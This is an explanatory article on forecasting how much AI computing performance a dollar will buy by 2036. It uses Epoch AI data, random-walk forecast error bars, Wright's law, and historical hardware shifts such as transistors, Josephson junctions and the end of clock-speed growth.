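# Hardware breakthroughs in compute-based AI forecasts: how to weigh them against the trend

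## Compute trends and the hardware changes they leave out

In AI, compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nearly all the compute behind today's leading systems comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The compute used for the largest systems has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for more than a decade, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that it will keep growing at that rate. This method, called trend extrapolation, leaves open how to account for a hardware advance that the past trend gives no reason to expect, such as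 a new kind of computer that does the same calculations for a hundredth of the price.

### Why forecasters count compute

To forecast how capable AI will be in ten years, we have to estimate how much compute developers will have and what they will be able to do with it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge that the amount of compute is easier to forecast, because its growth has been relatively steady for a decade or longer. It is harder to forecast what developers will be able to do with the compute, but forecasters can use scaling laws, which are empirical regularities in which a model's performance improves as a predictable power law when developers add compute and data. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls these laws surprisingly consistent across several orders of magnitude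 of compute.

If compute drives AI progress, a shortage of compute should slow that progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the "time horizon", a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Assuming that investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, they derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, systems that complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability would then arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The assumption rules out rapid software progress without growth in compute, and they call their experimental support limited. Still, the result shows that a forecast of AI progress can depend heavily on the compute forecast it uses.

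Raw compute doesn't capture how developers learn to do more with the chips they have. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches a given capability with a tenth of the compute, then 10²⁵ FLOP used with the new method count as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate the annual growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

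The algorithmic factor is the least certain of these numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 times a year, but its results for separate families of models range from 1 to 50. In a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the author guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It is also unclear whether the factors are independent, as they must be for the multiplication to work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move to the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more when a developer uses more compute, so some of what looks like algorithmic progress may be a by-product of growth in compute. If so, cheaper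 hardware would raise both.

### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast each one is and how long they run. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each input from data beginning in 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of training by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41, while total training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2. (The three growth rates multiply to only 3.6 because some models lack data on at least one input. For models with data on all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.) Because the growth rates multiply, each input's share of the growth is best measured by logarithms. By that measure, larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer training for a third and faster chips for roughly a quarter.

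The proportions are much the same at current rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but the hardware factor again comes to about a quarter of the total on a logarithmic scale. The gap looks far wider in ordinary numbers, since ten years at these rates would multiply training compute by almost ten million and performance per dollar by 54. Training compute now doubles every 5.2 months, so hardware that suddenly doubled performance per dollar would equal about five months of ordinary growth.

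Hardware still matters over ten years, because the factors that contribute more to compute growth are the most likely to run out. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop lengthening around 2027, at about nine months, because beyond that a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Spending has a ceiling too, though a distant one. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. No company can quadruple a bill of that size every year until 2036. As spending growth slows, a larger share of the remaining compute growth has to come from getting more compute per dollar.

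### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. It can rise even as chips become more expensive. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

The figure of 1.49 comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A trend fitted to either period alone would therefore differ greatly from the trend over all three years.

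Two features of this measure make it an imperfect test of whether a breakthrough has happened. First, it is an average weighted by spending, and chips on sale in the same quarter differ widely in performance per dollar. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on one of Google's TPUs bought about two and a half times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's newest chip in the data, partly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. A shift in spending from the Nvidia chip to that TPU would raise the average without any new technology. Second, the measure uses peak calculating speed, but real work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An advance in memory could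 therefore be worth a lot to AI developers but barely show in FLOP/s per dollar.

### Paradigms and breakthroughs

A hardware paradigm is a way of building computers that sets what engineers can improve. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the succession as mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Today's digital chips are almost all CMOS, the standard technology for making circuits from silicon transistors. The term also covers changes in how designers arrange circuits, including the one that matters most for AI, the move to graphics chips (GPUs). The speed of ordinary processors kept pace with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, until around 2005. But training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs were already built to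 compute in parallel. When AI researchers moved to GPUs around 2012, they gained far more than they would have from the increase in transistor count alone. The post concludes that Moore's law is useful within an era but describes the shift between eras poorly.

An off-trend breakthrough, or wildcard, is a hardware advance that lifts performance well above the trend forecast. A new paradigm doesn't necessarily qualify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, a period that includes the arrival of the integrated circuit and the GPU. If paradigm changes helped sustain that trend, a forecaster who extrapolates it and then adds a separate allowance for new paradigms is counting them twice.

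The risk of double counting is clearest for improvements that manufacturers have already announced. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year. The current one, Rubin, earned $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). For 2028 the company plans Feynman, which according to Jon Peddie Research will stack processor dies on top of one another, use custom memory and move to a finer manufacturing process. These changes are new, but they are already part of the trend, because a succession of such steps produced it. Announced products can also slip. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, described a one-year delay to the cabinet meant to house the 2027 chips. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, though Shilov noted in *Nvidia's Huang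 vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026) that its chief executive did not address the delay. The roadmap in The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* ends in 2028, so it does not cover the last eight years of a forecast to 2036.

Some technologies are not yet on the roadmaps but have research programmes, though they may never beat silicon at a competitive price. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the examples of optical computing, which calculates with light, and quantum computing. A forecaster can examine each of these and ask what it would have to achieve. For an advance that nobody has thought of yet, the only evidence is how often comparable surprises have happened in the past.

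It also matters whether a breakthrough raises performance once or makes it grow faster from then on. Lower numerical precision is an example of a one-time gain. Over the past decade, chip designers have cut the precision of the numbers in AI calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform. Epoch AI considers most of that gain used up, since little or no room remains below 4 bits. To compare the two kinds of breakthrough, suppose that price-performance grows 1.4 times a year from the end of 2026, and that at the end of 2031 it either jumps tenfold once or starts growing 2 times a year. By the end of 2036, the total gain is about 290 times with the jump and about 170 times with the faster growth. The faster growth overtakes the jump in 2038 and is ahead by more than three to one by the end of 2041. A forecast that mentions only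 "a breakthrough" doesn't specify which kind it means. Researchers call a sudden jump a discontinuity, and it can be measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. A tenfold jump on a trend of 1.4 times a year amounts to nearly seven years.

### Surprises in the other direction

Hardware can also do worse than the trend. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia told customers that systems shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15% more, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). The reason was soaring memory costs, according to Morganbesser's *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (2026). If performance stayed the same and the whole rise fell on the chips, a 15% increase would cancel about five months of progress at 1.4 times a year.

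That is a small setback, but supply chain disruptions could cause larger ones. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. A war over Taiwan could push price-performance down for years, even if laboratories elsewhere had invented better hardware. Forecasters who allow for hardware breakthroughs but not for such disruptions bias their forecasts upwards.

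### The running question

To test all of this, we can ask how much more AI computing performance a dollar will buy at the end of 2036 than at the end of 2026. This question covers only price-performance, not how much developers will spend or how good their algorithms will be.

The working trend is 1.4 times a year, which compounds to about 29 times in ten years. The latest measured rate is higher, but it covers only twelve quarters and essentially one change of chip generation. Longer records mostly show slightly lower rates. An older study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 1.4 times a year, and every 2.46 years for GPUs in general, or 1.33 times a year. Epoch AI's analysis of training length uses 1.35. These small differences become large by 2036, when 1.33 compounds to about 17 times and the six-decade rate of 1.5 to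 about 58 times, before accounting for uncertainty in the trend itself.

To include a wildcard such as a hardware breakthrough, a forecaster needs a probability for it. The forecaster can start with a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. For an event that could happen in any year, this is best expressed as a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The forecaster can then average two distributions for 2036, one with a breakthrough and one without, weighting each by the probability of that scenario. When a breakthrough is unlikely, most of the resulting mixture forecast is close to the trend.

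## Making the trend forecast, with its error bars

At the working trend of 1.4 times a year, a dollar will buy about 29 times as much AI computing performance at the end of 2036 as at the end of 2026. Even a gain of 100 times might lie well within the usual error of such forecasts, so a forecaster has to estimate how far ordinary progress strays from its trend before calling a gain a breakthrough. The first step is to decide what to measure and over which years, because those choices can change the central forecast by a factor of three or more.

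### Choosing the measure

Performance per dollar has several definitions. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) divides a GPU's theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Using 32-bit speed for every chip makes old and new ones comparable, but developers now mostly train AI systems at lower precision, where the same chips run faster.

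To get its figure of 1.49 times a year, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. Without such a correction, a series based on each chip's fastest format rises more steeply. If chips move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers over ten years, they do about four times as many operations, which adds roughly 15% a year to the trend. Most of the gain available from shorter numbers has already been made, so extending an uncorrected series would make the forecast for 2036 too high.

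Price can also be measured in different ways. In one comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per GPU includes networking and the rest of the machine. It also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index, whereas the figure of 1.49 is based on consumer prices.

The forecast also depends on which chips are included. The older Epoch AI study, which covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, counts each model once, regardless of sales. Including only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month raises the doubling time from 2.46 to 2.95 years and lowers the ten-year gain from 17 times to 10 or 11. The faster trend for machine-learning GPUs, with a doubling time of 2.07 years, is based on only 26 models. Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster growth came from laboratories choosing better GPUs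 over time, and preferred an estimate of about 2.5 years for hardware progress.

The running question is what a dollar will buy, so actual purchases matter more than the list of chips on sale. A suitable measure is the one behind the 1.49: peak performance corrected for the number of bits, averaged over all spending on AI chips in the last quarter of the year, in constant dollars. A forecaster who cares mainly about running AI agents should instead choose a measure that includes memory and the links between chips, and should choose it before looking at the trends.

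### Choosing the years

The longer record gives a slower trend. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is growth of 1.32 times a year. That compounds to 16 times in ten years, while 1.49 times a year compounds to 54. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, put the rate slightly lower, at 1.3 times a year, which compounds to 14 times in ten years. Even lowering the rate from 1.49 to 1.37 would cut the ten-year gain from 54 times to 23.

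The two rates also rest on different measures, so the difference between them doesn't establish that progress has sped up since 2023. With the correction for bits, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 of 2016. Over nine years, that is also 1.49 times a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that some of the gap between 1.32 and 1.49 comes from the choice of measure.

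The central forecast also depends on how the trend is fitted. Epoch AI fitted a line to twelve quarters of sales and found growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over ten years, that compounds to a 54-fold gain, with an interval of 22-fold to 159-fold. A cruder method compares only the first and last quarters of the same data. The average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. That is a 2.5-fold increase in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year, which compounds to a 29-fold gain over ten years.

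The working trend of 1.4 agrees with this end-to-end rate and with the older estimate for machine-learning GPUs, so it is a reasonable centre for the forecast. However, the disagreement among these methods suggests that the error bars should be wide.

### From a trend line to a random walk

The error bar on an ordinary trend line can be narrow. For the 470 GPUs, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years for the doubling time. Those limits imply ten-year gains of 22 and 13 times, both within a factor of about 1.3 of the central estimate. But the interval describes uncertainty about the slope of the line and assumes that each GPU is independent evidence. Chips released in the same year share factories, designs and market conditions, so 470 GPUs contain much less information about the trend than 470 independent observations would. Ordinary regression also assumes that hardware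 returns to the line after every deviation.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replace that last assumption by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level.

Suppose that chips in 2027 turn out 30% better per dollar than forecast. Under the regression model, we should expect that advantage to vanish in 2028. Under the random walk, it persists, and the forecast for every later year rises by 30%. The random walk is usually more plausible for hardware, because engineers still know how to make the better chip the next year, though some shocks do reverse, such as a price rise caused by a memory shortage. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially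 over short horizons.

They estimate the drift as the average yearly change in log cost over the past m years, and they assume that the cost will keep changing at that rate. The average depends only on the first and last observations, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between them. The end-to-end rate of 1.4 is therefore the right one to use with their method.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

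- New shocks arrive every year. If each shock has variance K² and the shocks are independent, then τ years of them have variance K²τ.
- The estimated drift differs from the true one. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.

Adding the two gives the formula:

**variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)**

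Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. For a forecast ten years ahead based on twelve yearly changes, the expression in brackets is 10 + 100/12, or about 18.3. Future shocks contribute 10 of this and uncertainty about the drift contributes 8.3, so a forecaster who treats the drift as known leaves out almost half the variance.

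The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few changes, so Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution when m is small. The formula applies equally to price-performance, because halving the cost of a calculation doubles the number of calculations a dollar buys, which changes only the sign of the logarithm.

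### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only the data from before them. From cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, they kept the 53 that had improved at a statistically significant rate. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes and forecast each later year up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the K estimated at the time so that they could pool steady technologies with volatile ones.

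The errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks add up to more than independent shocks would. In their corrected model, each year's change includes that year's shock plus a fraction θ (theta) of the previous year's. A θ of 0.63 matched the measured errors at nearly every horizon.

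There is some doubt about the 0.63 figure. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual cost records, they got an average of about 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too low to explain the forecast errors. The higher value may therefore be compensating for other faults in the model, and they say they cannot establish whether the model is correctly specified. This is tolerable for error bars, which should be as wide as the errors forecasters would really have made, because 0.63 reproduces those errors.

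The measured errors also include past breaks in trend. In several of the cost records, progress clearly changed pace, and Farmer and Lafond neither removed these episodes nor modelled them separately. Error bars built on their results therefore already allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency, and adding a separate allowance for those breaks would count them twice.

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme yearly shocks that occur more often than a normal distribution would predict. This is evidence against the idea that technologies typically advance in great leaps, but weaker evidence against rare leaps. When they simulated heavy-tailed shocks, forecast errors grew mainly at short horizons and hardly changed at long ones, so the model could fit well ten years ahead even if leaps occasionally occurred.

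Two more of Farmer and Lafond's results matter for a forecast to 2036. Their forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to the sixteen yearly changes they tested, and by roughly as much as they would if drift and volatility stayed constant. This favours using the longest comparable record rather than only the latest few years. They also found no significant tendency to forecast too much or too little progress up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, actual progress was somewhat slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

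### The interval for 2036

To apply the formula to AI chips, we need a value for K. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. K was 0.02 for American milk production, 0.15 for solar modules, 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard computer memory. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relationship, which gives a K of 0.28 for a technology that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. An alternative curve they fitted gives 0.23.

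Sales data on AI chips provide a rough check. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of the AI chips bought each year rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. The standard deviation of the two log changes is 0.31. Two observations are very weak evidence, but they don't suggest that AI chips improve more steadily than other computing hardware. A K of 0.3 is a fair working value.

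We can set m to 12, roughly the number of yearly changes since AI developers adopted GPUs in the early 2010s. With τ = 10, the standard error of the forecast is 0.3 × √18.3, or 1.28 in logarithms. A 90% interval based on Student's t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom extends 1.80 standard errors either way. That is 2.31 in logarithms, or a factor of about 10 (e^2.31).

The 90% interval therefore extends a factor of ten on either side of the central forecast of 29 times, from about 3 times to about 290 times. Half of the probability lies between 12 and 71 times. There is about an 18% chance of a gain of 100 times or more, and about a 1% chance that a dollar will buy less performance in 2036 than in 2026.

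A result ten times the central forecast has a probability of about 5%, even without a separate allowance for breakthroughs. This probability is higher under some reasonable assumptions, as the following table shows. Each row changes one feature of the basic calculation and keeps the central forecast at 29 times.

| Assumption | 90% interval, as a factor either way | Gain by the end of 2036 | Chance of ending ten times or more above the central forecast |
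|---|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation (K = 0.3, m = 12, θ = 0) | 10 | 3 to 290 | 5% |
| Mild autocorrelation (θ = 0.25) | 15 | 1.9 to 450 | 8% |
| Autocorrelation that fits the measured errors (θ = 0.63) | 22 | 1.3 to 630 | 10% |
| Volatility of transistors (K = 0.24) | 6 | 5 to 180 | 2% |
| Volatility of DRAM (K = 0.38) | 19 | 1.6 to 540 | 9% |
| Only the twelve quarters of sales data | 40 | 0.7 to 1,200 | 14% |

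Autocorrelation more than doubles the width of the interval, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 22, and doubles the chance of a tenfold surprise. Since the 0.63 value comes from the errors of real hindcasts, the basic interval is better read as the narrow end of what the evidence supports than as a cautious estimate. The last row of the table uses only the most recent data, less than three years of observations, which tell us so little about the drift that uncertainty about it outweighs all other sources of error.

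The record of technologies with well-established trends supports intervals this wide. Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected formula to solar modules, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. They had 33 yearly changes to work from, and the volatility was half what is assumed here for AI chips, but they still gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

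### How well the test carries over to AI chips

The 6,391 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because they overlap heavily and long records contribute far more of them than short ones. A forecast from 1980 to 1990, for example, shares most of its years with one from 1981 to 1991. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the record of American milk production, which improved by 2% a year, supplies 1,270 of the forecasts, while transistors, DRAM and hard disks together supply 985.

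Farmer and Lafond checked for this problem by giving each technology equal weight and by discarding a random half of the technologies. Neither check changed their results in any important way, but the checks also could not add computing records. Besides the three just mentioned, the only series they class as hardware is for laser diodes. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, many of them from a 1972 book, and most records cover fewer than twenty years. We could hardly tell from this data set whether forecasts for computing hardware err in a distinctive way.

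The choice of technologies probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only those that had improved over their whole record, which a forecaster partway through the record could not have known. The thirteen they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This selection tends to remove technologies that improve for a decade and then stall, which are the ones that extrapolation gets wrong. AI chips were selected in a similar way, since people ask about their future largely because they have improved so fast. Both facts suggest that the lower half of the interval should be somewhat wider.

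The upper half has a different limit. Each record follows one product, such as the transistor. If computer makers replaced transistors with something better, the cost of a calculation would drop sharply, but the cost of a transistor might not. The measured errors therefore include surprises within a technology, such as new materials and manufacturing methods, but may miss some of the gains from replacing one technology with another. A price-performance record for computing as a whole would include those gains. Farmer and Lafond mention that computers improved at an accelerating rate over very long spans, and suggest that a constant rate may be a fair approximation only for about fifty years or less.

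Expert judgement could fill some of these gaps, but it has a poor record. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They recommend using experts and statistical forecasts side by side, and say the main advantage of their own method is that we know how large its errors have been.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

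The random walk makes progress depend on time. Many economists and engineers prefer Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture and says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. The choice between them could matter a great deal for AI chips, because chip production has grown extremely fast and cannot keep growing that fast forever.

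Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the hindcasting with 51 of the technologies, adding production data to compare extrapolation over time with Wright's law. The two methods' forecasts were similar. When extrapolation over time missed badly, Wright's law usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate overall, even though the test gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

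The reason for the similarity is mathematical. If cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall in cost per year, so the two laws fit any data equally well. Cumulative production does tend to grow steadily, because good and bad years average out in a running total. Transistor costs, for example, fell by about 45% with each doubling of cumulative production, which grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Multiplying the two rates in logarithms gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.494, close to the measured 0.498. Adding production data also didn't reliably reduce the unexplained volatility, which fell from 0.240 to 0.226 for transistors, barely changed for DRAM, and rose from 0.314 to 0.364 for hard disks.

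Lafond and colleagues consider the time trend simpler and almost as accurate for forecasts in which production keeps growing as before. Wright's law becomes useful when a forecaster expects that growth to change. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Combined with the working trend of 1.4 times a year, this implies that the cost of AI computing has fallen by about 18% for each doubling of capacity. If capacity only doubled each year from now on, the same relationship would reduce the gain by the end of 2036 from 29 times to about 7.

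That calculation is fragile. It measures production in units of computing power, so better chips count as more production and the relationship is partly circular. AI chips also share their manufacturing technology with phones and other computers, which have a much longer production history. Using another product's learning rate does not help, because at the transistor's rate AI chips would have improved by nearly 2.8 times a year, twice the working trend. The causation may also run the other way, since people buy more computing when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and production is well established but its cause is not.

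Growth in sales has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Improvement in price-performance did not slow with it, and most of the gain came after mid-2024, with the Blackwell chips. This does not refute Wright's law, because over a few years the timing of a chip generation can easily hide any effect of production. But it gives a forecaster little reason to replace the time trend with Wright's law. A slowdown in production is better treated as one reason the gain by 2036 could fall in the lower half of the interval.

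## Testing extrapolation on past changes of hardware

The error bars for 2036 come mainly from records of single products, such as transistors and solar modules, so they may not reflect the gains from replacing one kind of computer with another. Computing has gone through several such changes since the 1940s. For each one, we can extend the trend from just before the change and measure the forecast's error.

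### From mechanical calculators to transistors

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled the price and speed of 253 computing devices, from nineteenth-century clerks adding by hand to the personal computers of 2006. The series tracks the cost of a standard set of calculations, in constant dollars, across every hardware paradigm up to the microprocessor.

Before the Second World War, the cost of computing fell so slowly that the fitted trend, 0.6% a year, does not differ significantly from zero. As late as 1946, in a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on a set of additions, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan averaged 120. A forecaster extending the pre-war trend in 1945 would have expected a dollar to buy about 6% more computing by 1955, but it bought 91 times as much. The early data are crude,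 and estimates of a machine's performance differ by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size cannot explain a 91-fold gain.

The median machine of the 1940s calculated 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900 to 1939, but its cost per calculation was lower by a factor of only 3.6, because the new machines were far more expensive. Price-performance therefore appears to have started growing faster when electronics arrived, without a sudden jump. A forecaster checking the old trend after two or three years might have found that it still fit fairly well.

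We can repeat the test for later decades. Nordhaus fitted a growth rate to each decade, and the table uses each rate to forecast the next decade.

| Forecast made in | Forecast gain over ten years | Actual gain | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.06 times | 91 times | 86 times too low |
| 1955 | 91 times | 70 times | 1.3 times too high |
| 1965 | 70 times | 38 times | 1.9 times too high |
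| 1975 | 38 times | 8.7 times | 4.3 times too high |
| 1985 | 8.7 times | 1,700 times | 190 times too low |
| 1995 | 1,700 times | 440 times | 3.9 times too high |

The forecast made in 1955 covers the switch to transistors, which appear in Nordhaus's computers from 1956, and it was nearly right. Transistors were a new hardware paradigm by any definition, but they did not lift price-performance above its trend. Vacuum tubes had been improving very fast, and transistors allowed progress to continue at a similar rate.

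The largest error came in 1985, when the hardware paradigm was not changing. Nordhaus notes that the gains of the preceding three decades came from improving one technology, the microprocessor, which descends from an Intel chip of 1971. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how the series was built, because the performance tests changed during the 1980s and small computers replaced mainframes in the data. However, when Nordhaus compared two performance measures for 1992 to 2002, they differed by only a factor of 2.7 over the decade. The statistical uncertainty is larger, and the 1985 forecast could have been off by a factor of about 40 to 1,000.

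A longer record would have improved the 1985 forecast but made the 1975 forecast worse. Extending the average rate since 1945 would have reduced the 1985 error from a factor of 190 to 44 and raised the 1975 error from a factor of 4.3 to 7.

Under the wider of the two intervals in the previous section, nine in ten forecasts should fall within a factor of 22 of the outcome. Two of these six forecasts were too low by much more than that, and the other four were too high by less than a factor of five. Six forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that extrapolating from the latest decade usually overestimates progress somewhat and occasionally underestimates it by far more.

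### IBM's superconducting computer

In the late 1960s, IBM began developing a replacement for silicon based on the Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors separated by an extremely thin insulating layer. The junction can switch in around ten trillionths of a second and gives off very little heat, but it works only near absolute zero, so IBM's computer would have had to sit in liquid helium. IBM ended its main programme in 1983. Its engineers had struggled to make a fast and reliable memory, and silicon had improved so much that the expected advantage no longer justified the effort.

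A forecaster in 1980 who raised the forecast because of Josephson junctions would have been right that price-performance was about to rise above its trend, but wrong about the reason, because the gain came from cheap silicon microprocessors. The episode also shows why forecasters must compare a new technology with the silicon chips that will be on sale when it reaches the market. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, a device that is ten times better than today's chips but takes ten years to reach the market will compete with chips 29 times better than today's.

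### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. For decades, engineers could raise clock speeds without overheating the chip because of Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor of 1.4, the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, takes up half the area and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, all running faster, without giving off more heat.

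This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. IBM's chief technologist for systems, Bernard Meyerson, told the New York Times that "classical scaling is dead" (*Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, 2004). The article reported that the thinnest parts of a transistor were by then only five or six layers of atoms thick. Current leaked through them even when the transistor was off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat.

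Few forecasts had allowed for this. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005), a lecture on Intel's processors, gave typical clock speeds of 100 megahertz in 1991 and 2.0 gigahertz (GHz) in 2001, a 20-fold rise in ten years. The same rise over the next ten years would have meant 40 GHz in 2011. Published forecasts were more cautious but still far too high. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, forecast 10 GHz within five years. Intel was aiming for 10 GHz by 2011, according to TweakTown.

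Intel's next Pentium design, Tejas, was meant to reach about 7 GHz. TechSpot recounts that an early sample reportedly needed 150 watts to run at 2.8 GHz, while the existing Pentium 4 needed about 84 watts at the same speed. Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004. In October, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) cited reports that the company had also abandoned a 4 GHz Pentium and would rely on larger memories and two slower processors per chip. AnandTech, describing an Intel presentation that called 2005 to 2010 the era of multi-core processors, asked what had happened to "the 10 GHz space".

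Even so, the industry's joint planning document kept the old trend. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005), known as the ITRS, forecast a fastest on-chip clock of 15 GHz in 2010, 33 GHz in 2015 and 73 GHz in 2020. Its engineers expected transistors to switch about 17% faster each year and assumed that clock speeds would rise at the same rate. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) kept the 17% for transistors but cut clock-speed growth to 8% a year, because a chip could not affordably use more than about 200 watts. The forecast for 2020 fell from 73 GHz to 12 GHz.

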